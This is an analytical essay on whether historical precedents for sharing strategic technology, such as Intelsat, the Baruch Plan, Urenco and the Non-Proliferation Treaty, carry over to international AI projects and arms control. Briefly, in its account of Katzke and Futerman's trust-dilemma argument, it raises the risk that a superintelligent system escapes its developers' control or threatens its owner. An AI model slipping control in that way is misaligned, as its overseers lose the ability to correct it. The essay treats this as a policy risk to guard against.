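That judgement is easy to make now that we know the satellites mostly carried telephone calls and television, and that Intersputnik, a small Soviet rival, had little effect. It would be unfair to judge Intelsat's founders with that hindsight. In the early 1960s, some American politicians believed that control of world communications might help decide which side dozens of new countries took in the Cold War. French officials told the Americans that satellites involved "strong national interests" and were not just a matter for telephone authorities.

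The evidence from those years still suggests that governments did not expect satellites to be decisive. The United States repeatedly invited the Soviet Union to discuss a global system, beginning in February 1963. Some of this was for show, since Chayes recommended holding the talks only after the negotiations with Europe had advanced enough to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". But the United States would be unlikely to make even a half-hearted offer of this kind for a weapon that it thought could win a war. The Pentagon also delayed its own satellite system for months while it looked into sharing COMSAT's, partly to save money, which would be unlikely if the government thought it was in a race for a decisive military advantage.

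A deeper difference between satellites and a decisive weapon is that sharing the satellite system made it more valuable to the United States, which led it, whereas each additional owner of such a weapon reduces the first owner's advantage. The United States could get what it wanted from satellites only if other countries joined. It needed them to agree on radio frequencies and to build or allow ground stations, and it could not win the goodwill of developing countries with a network that they did not use.

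Forethought is right that the United States chose an international system because satellites mattered strategically. But this does not show that greater strategic importance generally makes sharing more likely. Whether the leading country shares a technology depends on whether it gains more by bringing others in or by keeping them out. Intelsat shows that governments sometimes share technologies that matter to their security, but it does not show that they would share one whose value depends on exclusive possession.

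### Did the American lead make agreement easier?

One explanation for Intelsat's success is that the United States was so far ahead that its allies had no good alternative. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they negotiated together for the best terms they could get. The United States expected its lead to shrink and wanted an agreement while its position was still strong. Forethought thinks this imbalance is part of why the negotiations went so fast.

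Intelsat's later history fits the idea that a large lead makes agreement easier, though it is only a rough test. The first agreements came two years after the American law of 1962 and only six months after the Rome meeting. Negotiations for the permanent agreements began in February 1969, when European industry was stronger and France and West Germany were already developing Symphonie. Those negotiations took more than two years to produce a text, which came into force four years after they began and left the United States with much less control.

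This is only one comparison, however, and other things had changed besides the American lead. Many more countries took part in the second round, and they were writing permanent rules instead of temporary ones. Either difference would have slowed the talks even if the American lead had stayed the same. In 1964 the Americans had also been hurrying to get ahead of AT&T and of new transatlantic cables.

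The explanation works much less well for rivals. When Soviet officials finally met the Americans in Geneva in June 1964, they objected that the United States would have majority control because of its telephone traffic. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. It had also rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the United States had an even clearer lead in atomic weapons. A large lead seems to help when other countries want what the leader is offering and trust it not to use its position against them, but it gives countries that fear the leader a reason to refuse.

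## What happened when states tried to share or restrain decisive military technology?

There is no well-documented case of rival governments jointly building a militarily decisive technology, though they have sometimes agreed to limit one. Allies have occasionally built one together, but they have also refused to, or agreed and then changed their minds. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because no other technology of the past century looked as decisive to the governments deciding whether to share it.

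### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, needed a proposal for the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, turned to a panel led by the public administrator David Lilienthal. The panel unanimously rejected letting each country run its own nuclear plants under international inspection. It concluded that there was "no prospect of security" in a system that relied on inspection, largely because of national rivalries (quoted in Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024, *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*).

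The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 recommended that a UN Atomic Development Authority own and run all the mines, refineries and plants that produced material for bombs. The Authority would license, inspect and supply fuel to national power stations. It would also do its own research, including research on weapons, because, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a body that only policed others might not know enough to recognise a new threat. Common ownership would also have made cheating easier to identify. Any nationally owned enrichment plant would have been a violation, so inspectors would not have had to guess what its owners intended.

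The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal is much closer than CERN to a joint AI project among rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify ways of governing AI and list a historical precedent for most of them. They put "CERN for AI" under international monopoly, where the only precedent they give is the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal, marked "failed", and not CERN itself.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added penalties for violators and specified that no country could veto them in the Security Council, according to Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The plan he presented on 14 June 1946 had the United States hand over its knowledge in stages and keep its bombs until the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, starting with a treaty banning atomic weapons and the prompt destruction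 of all existing bombs. His proposal left the veto unchanged.

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the principles of the American Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that the plan stalled because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. According to the Department of Energy's *international control*, the plan had no prospect of adoption by early 1947.

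The main obstacle was probably that each side wanted the other to take the irreversible step first, although the veto was the most visible one. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they knew whether the controls worked. A different voting rule would not have solved that. Gromyko wrote 40 years later that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at a philanthropic organisation, quotes the passage in the magazine Asterisk. Gromyko was writing long afterwards and had defended the Soviet position, but his account fits the fact that both governments carried on building.

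The survivorship objection would lead us to expect the plan's failure, and the approaching Cold War does not fully explain it. In mid-December that year, a committee of the UN General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution on disarmament that used much of the Soviet foreign minister's wording. The two governments could still agree on a statement of aims, but not on an arrangement that exposed either of them to the other.

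The episode also gives advocates some encouragement. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) argue in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that a startling new technology and a sense of international crisis can turn a seemingly naive idea into official policy (AI Safety Fundamentals reprints the passage in *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*). The world had both in 1946. They add that such support can be "tenuous and fleeting", and muddled policymaking and secrecy helped weaken it.

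### Britain and the United States

In 1941 Britain was ahead in research on the atomic bomb. That summer a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and in October President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British were slow to respond because they thought they would give more than they gained. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them and were sharing much less information with them.

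Roosevelt and Churchill restored the partnership in the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. Britain let the US president decide what commercial benefit it would get after the war. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian oversaw the work, and about two dozen scientists from the British programme went to Los Alamos. In July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan.

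The Manhattan Project, in which British scientists worked with Americans, came closer than any other case to joint development of a decisive technology. It also showed a risk of sharing, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

The wartime partnership between the United States and Britain ended soon after the war. Few members of Congress knew of the Quebec Agreement, and Congress was alarmed by news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist. In August 1946 it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country. Britain decided in January 1947 to build a bomb alone. A year later it gave up its right to be consulted about American use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of technical information.

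Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In the autumn of 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made American leaders more eager to pool scientific effort with their allies. Congress amended US law in 1958 to permit exchanges of weapons designs, but only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own. Only Britain met that condition. The two countries signed a Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and Britain was soon building its own version of an American warhead. The agreement is still in force.

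Britain was an American ally throughout, so the alliance cannot explain why the United States shared nuclear technology with it, stopped, and then resumed. The decision depended on how much the United States gained by keeping the technology to itself. It shared in 1943, when it feared a German bomb and had a use for British scientists, and stopped in 1946, when it had a monopoly to protect. By 1958 Britain had the hydrogen bomb and was the one ally that could manage without American warhead designs. Secrecy towards the British no longer protected much, so the United States shared the designs. It shared satellites in 1964 because it needed other countries to use them.

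### Urenco

Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and bombs usually contain about 90 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium in gaseous form so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards. The same machines can make fuel or bomb material, and enriching uranium to fuel grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Making a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193 units of separation work, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. About 143 of those units, nearly three-quarters, go into enriching natural uranium to 4 percent.

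Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to share uranium enrichment technology in the Treaty of Almelo, signed on 4 March 1970. Their company, Urenco, still enriches uranium in all three countries and in the United States. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German utilities own the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and decides unanimously on sensitive matters such as technology transfers. The treaty forbids the partners from using the joint plants to make uranium for weapons, and international inspectors check compliance.

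Urenco is the hardest case for the survivorship objection. CERN's founders excluded even a research reactor, but three governments built Urenco into a lasting, profitable consortium for uranium enrichment, one of the two main routes to a bomb. Consortia can clearly succeed with dangerous technologies. Still, the partners were close allies, one of them already had nuclear weapons, and West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make any. They shared the production of reactor fuel, and none of them handed over a military advantage it hoped to keep.

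The Urenco consortium also had a serious leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Urenco's centrifuges went to plants in the United States as "black boxes", which the operator can run without access to the design. Non-proliferation specialists favour such arrangements because they let more countries buy fuel without learning how to make it.

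### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter rivals when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limited the spread of a decisive military technology. But they agreed mainly to restrain other countries. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, with no deadline. The rest promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, with technical help.

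The treaty was weak at first. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil initially stayed out. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". After India's test in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment tightened their rules, and the two superpowers pressed their allies harder not to build nuclear weapons.

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and 191 states have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some of the difference may be due to a poor forecast, because analysts then assumed that any country able to build the bomb would. Robichaud credits the treaty, security guarantees, export controls and the threat of sanctions or force, but thinks a general norm against acquiring the bomb may matter more than any of them. These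 causes reinforced one another, so it is hard to tell how much the treaty achieved on its own.

Inspections have had mixed results. Under a basic agreement, inspectors see what a government declares, and in the 1990s the IAEA learned of secret work in Iraq, North Korea and Romania. It then drew up stricter rules, which apply only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted them. The agency cannot punish violators. *Governing dual-use technologies* explains that the agency reports violations to the Security Council, where the great powers still have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

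The inspections that other countries accept under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty do not cover the great powers' own arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them at the end of the Cold War. The treaty therefore shows that rivals can cooperate to protect a shared advantage, which is much easier than giving one up.

### Failed alliances and modest exchanges

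Several attempts among allies failed. In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community, with a common army and budget. The French National Assembly rejected the treaty in August 1954, although France had proposed the community.

In November 1957 the defence ministers of France, West Germany and Italy secretly agreed to cooperate on modern weapons, including nuclear ones, and in April 1958 they agreed how to split the cost of a uranium enrichment plant in France. Charles de Gaulle returned to power that June and ended the nuclear cooperation within weeks because he wanted a purely French bomb.

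The Soviet Union promised in October 1957 to give China a sample atomic bomb and technical data. It broke the promise in 1959 as relations worsened. China finished the work alone and tested a bomb in 1964.

The United States proposed a Multilateral Force to NATO in the early 1960s. The best-known version would have been a fleet of 25 ships with 200 nuclear missiles and crews of mixed nationality. Washington hoped to give its allies, especially West Germany, a share in nuclear defence without giving them their own bombs, but it wanted to keep a veto over firing. Britain was lukewarm, France was hostile, and President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964.

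After the Cold War, American nuclear laboratories worked with Chinese ones from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005. The Americans and Chinese built a model storage site in Beijing, with cameras, encrypted locks and barcodes to track nuclear material. The Americans and Russians worked on a system to monitor Russian warheads. Both programmes aimed to prevent theft and accidents, and the scientists kept weapons designs out of them. The Chinese programme ended after a congressional report alleged large-scale spying, though later analysts discredited many of the report's claims.

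### The cases side by side

| Case | Allies or rivals | Joint building or restraint | How decisive the technology was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-American atomic work, 1943–58 | Allies | Joint building | Decisive | Began 1943, stopped 1946, resumed 1958 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Rivals | Both | Decisive | Never adopted |
| European Defence Community, 1952–54 | Allies | Joint building | High stakes, but an army and not one technology | France rejected it |
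| French-German-Italian agreement, 1957–58 | Allies | Joint building | Decisive if it had led to bombs | France ended it |
| Soviet help for China's bomb, 1957–59 | Allies | Help from one side | Decisive | Soviet Union ended it |
| Multilateral Force, early 1960s | Allies | Joint operation | Decisive, under an American veto | Abandoned |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Rivals and their allies | Restraint, mainly of others | Decisive | In force, with nine nuclear states |
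| Urenco, 1970 | Allies | Joint building | One step short of decisive | Still operating |
| US-China laboratories, 1994–99 | Rivals | Joint work on security | Low, with designs kept out | Ended amid spying claims |
| US-Russia laboratories, 1994–2005 | Former enemies | Joint work on security | Low to moderate | Ran for about a decade |

These cases are clearly connected to weapons and well documented, and most are familiar from the literature on nuclear history or AI. They do not come from a complete list of attempts, and almost all involve nuclear weapons and one of the two superpowers.

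The table gives no reliable success rate, because reasonable people would count the cases differently. Allies ended up with something lasting in two of their six cases. That falls to one in five if we leave out Urenco because it makes reactor fuel, and rises to three in seven if we instead keep Urenco and count the agreements of 1943 and 1958 separately.

The sample contains only one attempt by rivals to build decisive military technology jointly, and it failed. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a rate from very few cases when nothing else is known, adds one to the successes and two to the attempts. This gives (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or a one in three chance that the next attempt succeeds. That estimate is too high given what else we know about rival governments, but it shows how little one failure proves. A sceptic who puts the chance nearer 1 percent has to rely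 on a theory of why rivals refuse to build together.

### Inspections that expose secrets

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals would usually both be better off if they agreed to limit their weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because a government could let in enough inspectors to prove that it was not cheating. The difficulty is that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own side in a war.

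In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon and the other tries to catch it. The first state will keep to a deal if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

S is what the deal saves by avoiding an arms race, so it is also the most a cheating state can lose if caught. G is what that state would gain from the weapon, k is the cost of building for one period, and λ is the chance that the weapon is ready by the end of that period. τ is the chance of detection, and δ slightly discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment for cheating, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

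In an invented example, the deal saves 5 units of value, building the weapon costs 0.5 a month with a 10 percent chance of success, and δ is 0.99. If the weapon would gain its owner 30 units, the other side needs at least a 44 percent chance each month of catching a cheat. A more decisive weapon that would gain its owner 50 units raises that minimum to 89 percent.

Suppose the first state can safely admit only enough inspectors to give a 70 percent chance of detection. If it admitted more, its rival would learn so much about its defences that the rival would gain more from attacking or outbuilding it than from keeping the deal. The two states could then control the first weapon but not the second. The model therefore supports the survivorship objection, because higher stakes require closer monitoring, which reveals more.

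But Coe and Vaynman also conclude that rivals could always make a deal, however decisive the weapon, if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating. Military stakes make agreement harder but not impossible, and a good enough method of inspection can compensate for them.

The historical evidence comes from three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships, which spies could count because they took years to build in open shipyards. They could not agree to limit armies or aircraft, because verifying those limits required inspectors. Britain's Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen, which the First Lord called "the bareness of the cupboard".

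Saddam Hussein's Iraq had given up its banned weapons by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents among earlier inspectors while trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had banned weapons, and the 2003 war followed.

In the 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" of Soviet intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower ones. At one factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was a banned type without learning the details of other missiles.

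The laboratory exchanges also fit the theory. A Chinese test institute turned down a joint seismic experiment, apparently because the results could have helped the Americans work out how powerful past Chinese tests were. American and Russian scientists got around a similar problem with a device that measured a container of nuclear material and gave only a yes or no answer to an agreed question.

Coe and Vaynman judge how dangerous inspections were partly from what negotiators said while refusing them. This weakens their evidence, because a government that dislikes a treaty for other reasons can always say that inspections threaten its security. The private records they quote from Britain and Iraq are more convincing than public statements would be.

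### Telling civilian from military uses

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain that inspection is a bigger problem for some technologies than for others, depending on how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and they will see many other secrets if the technology is widely used.

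| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Possible with limited inspections, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Possible with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | "Dead zone", as with cyber weapons |

Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, as the arithmetic of enrichment shows, but nuclear technology has few uses and is kept in separate, guarded buildings. An inspector at an enrichment plant therefore learns little about tanks or radar. When West German officials objected to IAEA inspections in 1967, they worried that the Soviets would steal commercial nuclear secrets and did not mention wider military ones. This limited exposure is a better explanation of why the Non-Proliferation Treaty's inspections were acceptable than any lack of military importance.

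Vaynman and Volpe avoid much of the selection problem that affects lists of precedents. They tried to cover every type of modern weapon, 24 in all, and looked for failed negotiations as well as signed treaties. Only one of the five cases in the dead zone produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. It has no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale.

A technology can also move from one category to another. Early satellites were rare and easy to identify, and the superpowers agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s, many satellites and spacecraft had both military and civilian uses. A craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. An agreement on AI might likewise be easier to reach before the technology has spread widely through armies and industries.

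The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, doubts that technologies come with such clear properties. Most nuclear crises, she writes, were about where to draw the line between peaceful and harmful use, and governments and experts drew it through long negotiation. Iran's enrichment is one example. If she is right, the categories are partly a result of past diplomacy, and a technology whose peaceful and harmful uses look impossible to separate today might become easier to divide after years of work on definitions and methods.

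### What the theories imply for AI

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because military and civilian systems differ in their software but look much the same from outside, and because both armies and companies will use AI for nearly everything. They expect that the obstacles to controlling military AI will be insurmountable, and suggest that governments restrict how states use it instead of what they possess.

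They excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, from their 24 cases. They also describe AI as an enabling technology, so it might not have qualified. Their forecast is plausible, but it warrants some caution because it extrapolates beyond those cases.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the same two theories to reach a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It concedes that states probably can't control AI in general. But it argues that a project to build superintelligence would be fairly easy to distinguish from other AI work, because it would need the world's largest data centres, which satellites can see. Nobody yet depends on superintelligence either, because it does not exist. The argument's weak point is that companies also build enormous data centres for commercial reasons, and satellites can't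 show what the chips inside are doing. The paper acknowledges that its case would also weaken if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips.

Nuclear inspectors can detect at a distance the particles that centrifuges scatter when making weapons-grade uranium, but *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors also have no experience checking compliance from source code or trained models.

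How good the monitoring has to be depends on what states think they would gain by winning. *The Manhattan Trap* treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In its illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, because it may lose control of what it builds, and the state that held back gets 0. If p is the chance that the rival is holding back, restraint pays when

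10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one in nine. Very rough monitoring would do. If racing alone were worth 9, though, p would have to exceed one half, and if it were worth more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough, because each state would rather race even against a rival that it knew was holding back. So the argument over monitoring is partly an argument over how dangerous governments believe the technology is to the state that builds it.

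Both theories are about restraint. In a joint project, members would also see one another's work on the project, but each would still want to know whether another was running a secret programme at home. The Acheson-Lilienthal panel proposed to solve this by banning all dangerous national plants. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that giving a joint project a similar monopoly over AI would require less invasive monitoring than limiting many national programmes. That advantage depends on the members closing their own programmes first, which neither side would do in 1946.

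### Do allies build while rivals only restrain?

In the cases above, only allies built sensitive technology together, first Britain and the United States and later the three owners of Urenco. Rivals came closest in the 1990s, when they worked on locks, cameras and monitoring systems that made existing weapons safer but gave neither side new ones.

But cooperation between allies failed or broke off at least as often as it succeeded, usually because one government decided it would do better alone. De Gaulle wanted his own bomb, Congress wanted to keep the American monopoly, and the Soviet Union no longer trusted China. Before handing over technology it can't take back, a government also has to consider that its ally may become a rival.

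Arms control treaties have restrained rivals less than their number suggests. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control agreements since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Britain and the United States could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. The 1972 missile defence treaty limited systems that did not work well, and the United States left it once they looked more promising. The superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals when both had more than enough warheads to retaliate, so extra ones added little.

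The battleship treaties are the most serious challenge to this finding, because admirals in 1922 regarded battleships as the core of naval power. Emery-Xu and colleagues could answer that the treaties capped the size and number of ships that navies already knew how to build, and left them free to spend on cruisers, submarines and aircraft. That is fair, but almost any weapon has some substitute, so the same argument could be used to explain away every exception.

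Factors other than technology also affect these decisions. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that a change of leader or unrest inside a rival state can create an opening for arms control. Gorbachev's rise helped make possible the 1987 missile treaty, which covered much the same missiles that negotiators had failed to agree on four years earlier.

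## Is frontier AI militarily decisive, and do states treat it that way?

Today's frontier AI is probably not militarily decisive, but future systems might be, and the survivorship objection depends on that possibility. If AI never becomes decisive, it may have more in common with communications satellites than with the atomic bomb, and the precedents would be less misleading. Governments have to decide whether to share AI before anyone knows how powerful it will become, so their beliefs about it matter at least as much as what it can do.

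### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that superintelligence would bring a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". *The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, quotes both men. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND, Karl Mueller lists what advocates expect from AGI: attacks that other states can't stop, defences that can stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

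Cyber attacks are probably the most direct route to such an advantage. Armed forces need computers to find targets, relay orders and guide missiles. If a state's AI could find flaws in a rival's software faster than the rival could repair them, that state could begin a war by blinding the rival's forces and cutting them off from their commanders. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will be decisive, but he concedes in the same collection that such a one-sided ability "could greatly empower conventional operations", at least for a while. He adds that better targeting might help China knock out American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

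AI could also speed up military research. A state that could run thousands of copies of an expert engineer might design better drones, missile defences and ways of tracking submarines before its rivals. Brundage forecast in the collection that AI could do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, and would make cyber warfare and biological weapons much easier to pursue. But if many states and groups gained those abilities, military power would spread rather than concentrate.

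The argument for a lasting advantage usually depends on AI improving itself. The leading state's AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. How much a head start is worth depends on how fast the technology is improving. The figures below are simple arithmetic, not a forecast, and assume that two states improve at the same steady rate, with one always four months behind.

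| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage over a rival four months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| 1 week | More than 100,000 times |

Military power would not necessarily rise in proportion to AI capability, so the same short delay could matter very little or enormously. This is why Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a very sudden leap in military strength. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up with their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere. The leap would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a rival that could still destroy the leader's cities would be very hard to coerce.

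They do not think the same reasoning applies to AGI. A state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from developing it first, and other states could do the same. A joint AGI project may therefore involve lower military stakes than a joint superintelligence project, unless governments expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

### Copying, slow deployment and nuclear deterrence

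Knowledge about AI is hard to keep secret. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), points out that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and that OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through problems at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

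Companies can also train a model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies distilled its models using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader that speeds up may speed up its competitors too.

Some technological leads do last. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades because rivals lack the factories and practical skill. Arbel and Tokson think AI spreads more easily, but frontier AI runs on the chips those machines make, so part of a lead in AI could last as long.

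They also doubt that self-improvement would produce a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They argue that a competitor would soon catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. But if both sides improve at the same rate, as in the table above, the follower stays four months behind indefinitely. It would catch up only if the leader's progress slowed, and with very fast growth the leader might have time to use its advantage first.

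Fearon argues that even if superintelligence arrived soon and only one state had it, that state would still have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept almost all of them in flight, to escape retaliation. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and it could never rehearse the whole attack.

Destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons would require extremely high reliability. As an invented example, suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying all of them rises to 74 percent, which leaves about a one in four chance that at least one survives.

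This calculation treats each weapon as a separate problem. A cyber attack on the rival's command system might disable all the weapons at once, which makes it a more serious threat than a better missile. Fearon answers that states can keep their command systems off outside networks, and that an attack would usually disable them only temporarily. A state that feared a perfect missile shield could also smuggle bombs into the other country or deliver them by underwater drone. He admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he considers this fanciful.

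North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon thinks a country with AGI would face the same problem in invading a nuclear-armed state, however large its economy or drone fleet became.

New weapons also take time to deploy. Even with a good design for a drone swarm, the armed forces would still need factories and trained crews, and would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use it. Politicians and rival departments would argue over many of those decisions. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains may go to whichever state reorganises its defence industry best, which depends on government as much as on AI.

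His argument is convincing for nuclear powers, but it gives little reassurance to countries without nuclear weapons. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and much better AI might be decisive against a similar opponent. AI is less likely to let the United States or China coerce the other, and the precedents give the least support to an agreement between those two.

### Why beliefs matter more than capabilities

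Governments once kept magnetic fusion research secret because of what they thought it might do. Mueller similarly argues that a nuclear-armed government might attack first if it feared its rival was about to acquire an AI that could disarm it, even if no such AI is possible.

A government can refuse to share AI even if it is far from sure that AI will be decisive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a joint project would save a government 5 units of value, while sole possession of a decisive technology would be worth 100. It would then prefer to work alone if it saw more than a 5 percent chance of both AI being decisive and its own project getting there first. A government that expected to lose the race would have more reason to share, because sharing might protect it from a rival's monopoly. The main obstacle to sharing is therefore what the leading government believes about these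 odds.

Underestimating AI's military value makes agreement easier. A government that does so may join a consortium readily and regret it later, when its incentives suddenly change, as Levin and Maas warned. Sarah Kreps, in her paper in the Kreps and colleagues collection, expects the most danger in a long period before AGI when neither side knows how far the other has progressed.

The belief that states are in a race can also be self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson argue that if one state invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race, its rival has a reason to do the same, and each then takes the other's spending as proof that the race is real.

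### Could decisiveness make cooperation easier?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and conclude that states should want to cooperate. They argue that the power that makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes the race dangerous to the winner. This challenges the survivorship objection, which treats high military stakes as an obstacle to agreement.

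They argue that if the United States were about to build something that could cancel China's nuclear deterrent, China might attack American data centres before it was finished. Secrecy would not help, because a leaky project would let China keep up and a perfectly secure one might provoke an attack. They also warn that the winner could lose control of the system, and that anything strong enough to defeat foreign armies would be strong enough to threaten its owner. Finally, the few people who controlled it could use it to seize power at home.

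If these dangers are large enough, the race is a trust dilemma. The table shows the payoffs Katzke and Futerman assign to it, with state A's first in each cell.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does best by doing what the other does, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable.

People who think a race is inevitable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. Raising the value of racing alone from 2 to 15 turns the first game into one.

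| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 15 |
| **A races** | 15, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each although both would prefer 10.

The two games differ only in what a state expects from racing alone. Suppose that a safe victory is worth W, that a disaster such as war or loss of control is worth 0, and that x is the chance of disaster. The state prefers mutual restraint if

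W × (1 − x) < 10

If the government mainly wants safety, it might value victory at 12, only slightly more than restraint. A 17 percent chance of disaster would then be enough to deter it. If it wants to dominate the world and values victory at 30, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 67 percent to deter it. These values are also invented, but they show why Katzke and Futerman need to assume that states mostly seek security rather than conquest.

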